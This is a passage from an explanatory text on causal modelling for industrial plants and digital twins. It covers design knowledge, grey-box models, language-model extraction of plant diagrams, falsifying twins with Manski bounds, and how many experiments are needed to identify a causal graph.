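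The data contained seven variables. The researchers drew the reference graph, which has six arrows, from the unit's heat balance. The fossil feed, the biological feed, the feed temperature and the catalyst circulation each affect how much coke the unit burns. That amount affects steam production and the temperature of the regenerator, where the coke burns.

Cao and colleagues first ran DirectLiNGAM and GFCI, which combines GES and FCI, without any design knowledge. They then ruled out all arrows into the two feeds, because engineers set these. Finally, they also ruled out all arrows from steam production and regenerator temperature, which they regarded as outputs.

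| Knowledge supplied | DirectLiNGAM, right and wrong arrows | GFCI, right and wrong arrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 right, 11 wrong | 3 right, 6 wrong |
| Inputs | 3 right, 9 wrong | 3 right, 3 wrong |
| Inputs and outputs | 5 right, 4 wrong | 5 right, 2 wrong |

Precision rose from 0.21 to 0.56 for DirectLiNGAM and from 0.33 to 0.71 for GFCI, and recall rose from 0.50 to 0.83 for both. Part of this improvement was automatic, because the supplied knowledge rules out 20 of the 42 possible arrows, none of them in the reference graph. That raises the chance that a random arrow is right from 14% to 27%. Both algorithms' precision rose by more than that, and each found two more of the real arrows.

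However, the reference graph and the supplied knowledge both came from the engineers' understanding of the process, so the test can't show whether that understanding is right. In many catalytic crackers, for example, a controller holds the reactor's temperature steady by adjusting the flow of hot catalyst from the regenerator. The regenerator's temperature then affects the catalyst flow, and treating that temperature as a pure output would wrongly exclude this effect from the graph.

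Design knowledge can instead make an arrow more or less likely without deciding whether it belongs in the model. In *Causal Inference for Root Cause Analysis in Safety-Critical Engineering Systems* (2026), Perivolaki, King and Moulitsas plan to use it this way to find out why jet engines built to the same specification use different amounts of fuel. They intend to run several discovery algorithms and give each arrow a confidence score based on how consistently the algorithms find it and how well it fits the engineering knowledge.

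The project is in its first year and has no measured gains yet. Perivolaki and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which physical knowledge improved the recovered graphs. They note that most discovery methods assume no feedback loops, although engines have them. If all the algorithms make this false assumption, they could agree on a wrong arrow and so give it a high score.

### Using a graph that engineers already have

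When engineers can draw the whole causal graph, they can skip discovering it from data and use the data only to estimate the effects. Yang and Bequette (2022), in *Observational process data analytics using causal inference*, did this at a steel plant where solid deposits sometimes clogged the channel for the liquid steel. Scrap makes steel dirtier, which should cause more clogging. But in two years of records, clogging was less common when the recipe contained more scrap, so a machine-learning model that predicted clogging well seemed to support adding scrap.

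The plant had changed the scrap along with other ingredients and settings to follow its recipes, so the correlation mixed their effects. Yang and Bequette drew a causal graph from knowledge of the process, used it to decide which variables to adjust for, and got a strategy that agreed with the engineers' understanding. The agreement is some evidence for the strategy, because the choice of adjustment variables doesn't determine the sign of the estimated effect. It is weaker evidence than an experiment with the scrap would be, because a confounder missing from the graph could have distorted the estimate.

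### Grey-box fitting

A grey-box model builds design knowledge into its equations. The engineer takes the form of each equation from physics, leaves the uncertain numbers as parameters, and chooses the values that best reproduce the log. This way, Won's models with known equations predicted the effects of new inputs almost exactly.

Units restrict the form of an equation. Suppose the temperature rise in the water line is a product of powers of three quantities: the heater's power in kilojoules per second, the flow in litres per second, and the water's heat capacity in kilojoules per litre per degree. The result must be in degrees. Only the heat capacity's unit includes degrees, in the denominator, so the formula must divide by the heat capacity. It must then multiply by the power to cancel the kilojoules, and divide by the flow to cancel the litres and seconds. The temperature rise is therefore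 a constant times power / (heat capacity × flow), and the data are needed only to find the constant.

*Graph models for engineering design* (Coatanéa, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) combines reasoning from units with data and a causal ordering to model a ball moving through a fluid. Reasoning from units works only if the list of quantities is complete. If the pipe also loses heat to the room, for example, the formula needs another term. Units also don't determine the direction of cause and effect, since the same formula applies to both pumps.

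Component data can separate parameters that the log can't. Suppose the heater may deliver only a fraction *e* of its recorded power, and the true flow may be *m* times the meter's reading:

temperature rise = e × power / (4.2 × m × flow reading)

At a recorded power of 42 kilowatts and a flow reading of 2 litres per second, the water warms by 4.5 degrees instead of 5, so *e*/*m* is 0.9. The heater may have lost 10% of its output, or the true flow may be 11% higher than the reading. More readings of the same quantities would not show which, just as the record of tank 1 could not show which of the two tanks leaked. But if the meter is accurate to within 1%, *m* is between 0.99 and 1.01. The heater must then be delivering between 89% and 91% of its recorded power, so it makes sense to repair it.

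An engineer who has the control program does not need to estimate the controller's equation from the log. The program can also help the engineer find an instrument, as it did for the distillation column.

### Where physical knowledge comes from

One might object that design knowledge itself had to be learned from data. People learned physical laws that way, so it might seem that a good enough algorithm could learn them from a plant's log.

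But people learned these laws largely from experiments. To measure the heat capacity of water, they supplied known amounts of heat to known amounts of water. Valve manufacturers put a valve on a test bench, set the pressure and the opening, and measure the flow. Because the experimenter chooses the inputs, the weather and the controllers can't influence them. Rotari and Kulahci (2025), in *Correlation to causality*, note that engineers have long used randomised experiments in development and production, but that such experiments are often impractical or unethical in medicine and the social sciences.

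A plant's historical data is a poor substitute for a design model, partly because operators and controllers keep the plant steady. Rotari and Kulahci point out that sensors and operating conditions change over the years, which often leaves only the most recent data usable. Companies also collect much of the data for other purposes, such as tracing a bad batch.

Physical laws also rest on evidence from many different systems. In one plant, flow and heater power may always rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the same energy balance holds in every boiler, kettle and radiator, and flow and power don't rise together in all of them.

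Astronomy is less of an exception than it seems. Nobody can move a planet to see what happens, but astronomers could compare planets, moons and comets on many different orbits, and Newton also drew on experiments with pendulums and colliding bodies.

Some design knowledge doesn't come from measurements of the plant. For example, engineers know that a program reads a certain temperature sensor because a programmer wrote it that way. The laws in a design model did come from data, but those data include experiments and other systems that one plant's log does not contain. Using those data requires assuming that the valve in the plant still behaves like the one on the test bench, which may be false if the valve is worn or dirty.

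### Extracting the structure with language models

Companies often have no ready-made model to give to an algorithm. In *Diagnosing Systems through Approximated Information*, Diedrich and Niggemann attribute this to the cost of building one and to experts' reluctance to share their knowledge. Many plants have diagrams, but often only on paper or as scanned images.

Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, tested whether the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro can turn piping and instrumentation diagrams into graphs. They used one diagram of a nitrogen plant, with 53 connections, and one of a plant that cleans flue gas, with 101. They ran each method ten times. When the model read a diagram and produced the graph in a single step, it found 56% of the connections for the nitrogen plant and 59% for the flue gas plant.

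The researchers then split the task between two copies of the model. The first listed the labels of the equipment and instruments almost perfectly. The second used this list, a short description of the process and a document of general design rules to work out the connections. It found 81% and 74% of them, but only 50% and 38% without the description and the rules.

The second copy did not have the diagram, so it inferred the connections from the labels and from how engineers usually build such plants, such as by sending a controller's signal to a valve. It could miss an unusual pipe or a later modification, even if the diagram showed it clearly. An engineer needs the diagram most for these details, because general knowledge can't supply them. Some of the proposed connections were also wrong. Correcting the graphs would have taken an average of 24 changes for the nitrogen plant and 48 for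 the other.

Control logic is hard to extract from page images too. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes an attempt to extract it from a 6,979-page document with the model Qwen 3.5. The model copied 75% of the equations exactly on a sample of 100 pages, but only 36% on the full document. Only about half of the connections it reported were right, even by a lenient standard. The study did not measure how many real connections the model missed.

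Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but an engineer should still check the extracted graph before using it to restrict a discovery algorithm. If a misread page leads the engineer to forbid a real arrow, the algorithm can't restore it with any amount of data. The team on the power-plant project learned only later that the control logic was also available as a structured export. They advise others to find out which software produced a document, and whether that software can export the information directly, before extracting it from the pages.

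## How can a design model be tested, and which experiments settle what the data cannot?

A design model copied correctly from the diagrams can still be wrong about the plant. The installers of the water line may have put the flow meter after a branch instead of before it. The valve may have worn since, or a maintenance crew may have added a bypass pipe without updating the drawings. Some effects never appear on a piping diagram, such as heat from a nearby steam pipe. Errors like these can change the causal graph as well as the numbers. With an open bypass, for example, closing the valve no longer stops the flow.

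### What residuals show

Engineers usually look for such errors in the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the model's predictions. The design model of the water line predicts that the water warms by 5 degrees at 42 kilowatts and 2 litres per second. If it warms by only 4.5 degrees in the log, the residual is −0.5. The heater might be delivering only 90% of its recorded power, the reading might be half a degree too low, or the pipe might be losing 4.2 kilowatts to the room. These faults produce different residuals at other settings:

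| Fault | 42 kW, 2 litres/s | 21 kW, 2 litres/s | 42 kW, 1 litre/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater delivers 90% | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Reading 0.5 degrees too low | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pipe loses 4.2 kW | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

We can use a log to tell these faults apart if it contains all three settings, but not if the line always ran at 42 kilowatts and 2 litres per second.

Mass balances work in the same way. Suppose one meter shows 2 litres per second entering a line and another shows 1.9 leaving it. If both are accurate to within 1%, measurement error can explain only about 0.04 of the 0.1 difference. Either water is escaping through a leak or a pipe missing from the drawing, or a meter is less accurate than its data sheet specifies.

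Small residuals are weaker evidence, because a wrong model can also fit. Engineers often shrink the residuals by adjusting parameters until the simulation matches the log. Gonzales, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification, Validation, and Calibration Through a Causal Lens* that this creates a false expectation that the simulation will match reality. If the thermometer is at fault but an engineer lowers the heater's efficiency in the model to 90%, the residual at the usual setting disappears. At 84 kilowatts, the adjusted model then predicts that the water will warm by 9 degrees, when it will really warm by 10.

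### Comparing the simulation's causal graph with the plant's

Gonzales and colleagues propose comparing causal models of the simulation and the real system, rather than just their data. They manipulate the simulation's inputs and test which other variables respond, then use the PC algorithm to remove false links and SINDy to fit an equation for each variable. For the real system they may have only one recording, so they start from the links that its construction allows and apply PC and SINDy to those. A missing link or a different coefficient then points to the part of the simulation that needs correcting.

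They demonstrated this on a simulation of four connected water tanks and two pumps, in which a valve divides each pump's flow between two of the tanks. In place of real measurements, they used a second version of the simulation with added noise and one altered parameter. Both versions gave the expected graph, and nearly all the fitted coefficients agreed to within 0.01. The exceptions were the effects of pump 2 on the two tanks it feeds. Its effect on the first tank halved, from 0.838 to 0.419, and its effect on the second tripled, from 0.240 to 0.718. These changes are what would happen if the pump itself was unchanged but the share of its flow going to the first tank fell from 80% to 40%.

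A real plant would be a harder test, because the altered version shared the original's equations and had no hidden causes. The comparison also depends on discovery methods that make mistakes. In an earlier test on the same four tanks, PCMCI missed a real link between two of them, and an engineer could have mistaken that omission for a fault in the simulation. The team's results from a real test rig were preliminary.

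### Why past data cannot certify a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, used to predict how it will respond to actions. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for practically every starting state and every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have if somebody took those actions. The twin has to predict how often each outcome would occur, but not the result of each individual run.

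Their example is a fleet of cars. Braking hard works well with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers with old pads know this and avoid braking hard, but the log doesn't include the age of the pads. Suppose the log contains 1,000 emergency stops from the same speed. In 600 of them, the driver braked hard and the car took 30 metres to stop on average. In the other 400, the car would have needed 50 metres on average if the driver had braked hard. If every driver had braked hard, the average would have been 38 metres.

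A correct twin predicts a stopping distance of 38 metres, and a twin that leaves out wear predicts 30. An engineer who compares both with the recorded stops will wrongly choose the twin that leaves out wear, because it matches them perfectly.

Cornish and colleagues restate the standard result that a log alone can't determine what a sequence of actions would do in general if people sometimes did something else. The 400 cautious drivers never braked hard, so any assumption about how their cars would have skidded fits the log, and no amount of such data can show that the twin is correct.

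A model can be certified under an assumption such as ignorability, which holds if somebody chose the actions at random. Cornish and colleagues prove that it also holds if the earlier readings and the actions fully determine each new reading. They suggest that this may be reasonable for some low-level physics and engineering, but the log must then contain everything that matters, including the condition of the brake pads.

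### Manski's bounds

Past data can still refute a twin. In 1990 the econometrician Charles Manski showed how to bound an average outcome without assuming anything about why people acted as they did. Suppose engineers know that every stop from this speed takes between 20 and 60 metres, however the driver brakes. The average for the 400 unknown distances must also be in that range. If everyone braked hard, the overall average would then be between these two values:

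0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 metres

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 metres

A twin that predicts 45 metres must be wrong, whatever the hidden causes. The twins that predict 30 and 38 metres both pass. The gap between the bounds is the 40-metre range multiplied by the 40% of drivers who did something else. Recording more stops would make the estimates of both bounds more precise but would not narrow the gap.

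Long sequences of actions make the bounds much wider. If 60% of drivers take the specified action at each of four steps, independently, only 13% follow the whole sequence, and the bounds cover 87% of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues therefore derived bounds for narrower groups, such as patients whose blood pressure stays low during treatment. Nobody knows whether a patient who received a different treatment would have stayed in the group under the specified one, so the bounds include every patient who belonged to the group for as long as their treatment followed the specified sequence. The bounds are narrow if doctors nearly always give such patients the specified treatments. No tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

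### Testing the Pulse simulator

Cornish and colleagues applied this test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with hospital records of the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The actions were hourly doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They used 5% of the patients to choose what to test and the rest to run the tests.

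The researchers rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses that would be true if Pulse were correct, with at most a 5% chance of even one false rejection. The rejections involved nine quantities, mainly in blood chemistry. For example, they rejected 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride and 21 of the 94 about sodium. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and overestimated sodium. With Manski's original bounds, the researchers could reject only 22 of 690 hypotheses.

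None of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate failed, but the bounds may have been too wide to reveal an error in how Pulse simulates it. The rejections don't show that Pulse's equations for blood chemistry are wrong, because some of the errors may come from the starting values. A user can start the simulation with a patient's own heart rate and blood pressure, but the version tested starts blood chemistry at default values.

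In a plant, the bounds are narrowest for actions that operators and controllers usually take. They are useless for a setting that nobody has tried, because its outcomes are all unknown. The test also requires many independent runs, so it suits batches better than one continuous log. The system must not change between testing the twin and using it.

*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a simulation of weight-loss treatments, comparing four twins that fitted the same data but whose predictions differed by more than a percentage point of weight loss. Correcting the predictions with patient data brought them to within a few hundredths of a point of the truth, assuming the records included all the relevant reasons for treatment decisions. For patients unlike those in the data, an extrapolation that used no knowledge of the mechanism was wrong by half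 a point, and nothing indicated the error.

### Experiments on a running plant

The simplest experiment is a step test, in which an operator changes one input, holds it at the new value and records the response.

Raising the valve's resistance by 10% is enough to show which of the two pumps the water line has. The water then warms by 5.5 degrees instead of 5, but only if the pump keeps the pressure constant.

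The response to a step also shows how long the effect takes to appear and how quickly it builds up. But something else may change at the same moment, so the operator should repeat the step in both directions at randomly chosen times. Each step can spoil some product or set off an alarm, and a slow process may need hours to settle before the next one.

A small random test signal disturbs the plant less but takes longer. Suppose a computer switches the heater at random between 1 kilowatt above and 1 kilowatt below its usual power. At a flow of 2 litres per second, the temperature differs by 0.24 degrees between the two settings. If other disturbances shift each reading independently by about 0.5 degrees, the engineer needs about 1,800 readings to estimate the effect with a standard error one tenth its size. At one reading a minute, this takes about 29 hours. Doubling the signal to 2 kilowatts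 either way cuts the time to about 7 hours but doubles the disturbance to the product.

Operators can also change a controller's setpoint. This is often the safest option because the controller keeps correcting disturbances, but it also limits how far and how fast the inputs move.

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish between hard and soft interventions. A hard intervention, like do(X = x), replaces a variable's usual causes. A soft one changes how the variable behaves but leaves those causes in place, as when an engineer adds a test signal to a controller's command. Soft interventions are often cheaper and safer, but they don't remove confounding, so the engineer still has to use the test signal as an instrumental variable.

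After an experiment, the engineer can compare the measured response with the twin's prediction. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes matching the averages and covariances from the stricter requirement of matching the whole distribution. For example, a twin could correctly predict the average temperature after a step but miss the occasional overshoot that damages the product.

### How many experiments does a causal graph need?

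An engineer who only wants to know what the heater does needs to vary only the heater, however many sensors the plant has. Finding the entire causal graph takes more experiments, and Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many can be needed for N variables in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*.

Randomising X but not Y shows whether X directly affects Y. If X doesn't, Y may still affect X, but this experiment can't detect that because randomising X removes any effect Y has on it. The engineer can settle the question by randomising Y but not X, or by recording both without intervening to see whether they are linked at all. Randomising both at once gives no information about the link between them.

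If experimenters can randomise only one variable at a time, they may need N − 1 experiments. If they can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 are enough, with the logarithm rounded down. For eight variables, numbered 0 to 7, these four are sufficient:

1. Randomise variables 1, 3, 5 and 7.
2. Randomise variables 2, 3, 6 and 7.
3. Randomise variables 4, 5, 6 and 7.
4. Record all eight without intervening.

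For every pair, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one variable but not the other. The fourth shows which pairs are linked, and a plant's ordinary log may already provide it. For 40 variables, six experiments are enough, compared with 39 when varying one at a time. But each of the six randomises about half the plant's variables at once. If the operators allow at most four variables to be randomised per experiment, the formula gives 19.

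These numbers apply when data are unlimited and there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no effects that cancel. An experimenter must also be able to randomise every variable, which is rarely possible for, say, a winding's temperature.

Eberhardt and Scheines show that one experiment can be enough if it uses soft interventions. The engineer adds independent test signals to many variables at once. Suppose X and Y are linked, and the engineer adds a signal to X. If X affects Y, the signal will generally be related to Y as well. If Y affects X, the signal is unrelated to Y until the analyst holds X fixed. However, the analysis needs more independence tests, with more variables held fixed, and therefore more data.

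Existing knowledge can also reduce the number of experiments. Three graphs of the motor's load, winding temperature and casing temperature are consistent with its log. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) shows that randomising the middle variable, here the winding temperature, is enough to choose between them. If load heats the winding, which heats the casing, only the casing temperature responds. If both arrows are reversed, only the load responds. If the winding temperature affects both of the other variables, both respond.

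Eberhardt conjectured that the number of experiments needed after passive observation depends on the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024) reports that later researchers confirmed such a relationship. In one of Eberhardt's examples with five variables, observation reduces 29,281 possible graphs to 12, and two experiments are enough to find the right one.

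Hidden common causes make the problem much harder. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments would still be enough. But Pepinsky (2014), in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*, quotes a later paper by Eberhardt which concludes that such experiments need an additional assumption about the form of the equations. The alternative is a large set of experiments that each control many variables at once. Eberhardt's later paper, *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, describes two different systems with three measured variables that no experiment on those variables can tell apart. An experimenter would also have to control two unmeasured variables to find out whether one of the three directly affects another.

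*Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) allows for both feedback and hidden common causes. Its experiments can recover every arrow between the measured variables. They detect some hidden causes by comparing what happens when a variable happens to have a certain value with what happens when someone sets it to that value. The method can find every hidden common cause except those between two variables that directly affect each other. In a plant, a controller's output and the variable it controls can be such a pair.

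### Testing where the models disagree

Most engineers want to know which of a few candidate models to trust, so they don't need to consider every possible graph. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without experiments, a learner's worst-case error is at least half of the largest disagreement between models that fit the log, and more data of the same kind can't reduce it below that. Suppose two models fit the log equally well but predict different results for 60% of the experiments an engineer might run. A learner given only the log has to give the same answers whichever model is true, so its answer for each disputed experiment is wrong under at least one of them. Its error rates under the two models therefore add up to at least 60%, which means at least one of them is 30% or more.

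The researchers' procedure chooses experiments as follows:

1. Collect all the candidate models that fit the log.
2. Find the cheapest permitted experiment for which two of them predict different results.
3. Run it, and discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no experiment within a chosen cost limit can separate the remaining models.

If the true system was among the candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the result of every permitted experiment within the cost limit. An engineer can check that the procedure has reached this point without knowing which model is true.

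The three models that fitted the motor's log gave different predictions for 20 amps, but a less risky test at 13 amps can come first. At that current with the conveyor running, the square law predicts that the winding will settle at 84.5 degrees above the surrounding air, the straight line predicts 82 and the conveyor rule predicts 72. A sensor accurate to within a degree is enough to choose between them.

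Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits. One digit determines which of the other two to check, and the network must report whether the chosen digit is at least 5. In the observed images, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could do the task from colour alone. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers changed one digit or its colour and scored the answers by the digits' shapes, the networks were wrong in 26% of cases.

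The researchers then examined 15 networks that used shape, colour or a mixture of both. The procedure intervened by recolouring or replacing digits, and it stopped after an average of 13.6 interventions per image. In total, it took about an eighth as much work as choosing interventions at random. The final guarantee was correct in all 1,728 runs in which the candidates included the true description.

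The guarantee can fail without warning if none of the candidate models is correct. Three further networks had a shortcut that bypassed a unit that was important in every candidate model. Since the candidates did not differ on that unit, testing it would not help the procedure choose between them. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and raised the limit on experimentation, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these.

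An engineer faces the same danger if all the candidate models come from the same incomplete drawings. Some experiments should therefore test predictions that the models agree on. If the models are all wrong about 5% of possible experiments, about 60 random tests give a 95% chance of finding an error. Plants are harder to test than these networks because their responses are noisy and nobody can return a plant to exactly the same state for each test.

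### When an experiment is unsafe

Some experiments are too dangerous to run, such as disabling a reactor's cooling to measure how fast it heats up. One alternative is to make a much smaller change to the cooling and use a physical law to extrapolate. This works only if the same mechanism still applies at the dangerous setting, and it may not if, for example, the coolant starts to boil.

Engineers can also use a test rig for experiments that would be dangerous in the plant itself. The rig that Gonzales and colleagues used, at the University of Michigan, has one steel vessel inside another. Helium escapes from the inner vessel through an artificial crack about a millimetre wide, which helps researchers study accidents in gas-cooled reactors. A rig or test bench can show how a component behaves, but not how it interacts with the rest of a particular plant. To test that, engineers may have to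 wait until the plant first starts up or is shut down for maintenance.

Another option is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new way of making decisions would perform from records of an old one. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that the standard methods give more weight to records in which people acted as the new policy would. Suppose operators chose a high setting 2% of the time, and the new policy would choose it 50% of the time. Each of those records counts 25 times, so a few unusual readings can dominate the result. The method also assumes that the log contains everything relevant that the operators considered. A controller that follows its program exactly can meet this condition if the log includes all its inputs, but the log will then show only one action for each situation.

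If no safe experiment can separate the remaining models, the engineer can look for an action acceptable under all of them. Suppose the motor's winding can tolerate 160 degrees above the surrounding air. The engineer can't approve 20 amps, because the square law predicts 200 degrees. At 16 amps with the conveyor running, the three models predict 128, 112 and 72 degrees, so this current looks safe whichever is right. But none of them includes dust in the vents, which would raise the temperature to 192 degrees, so someone should inspect the vents first.
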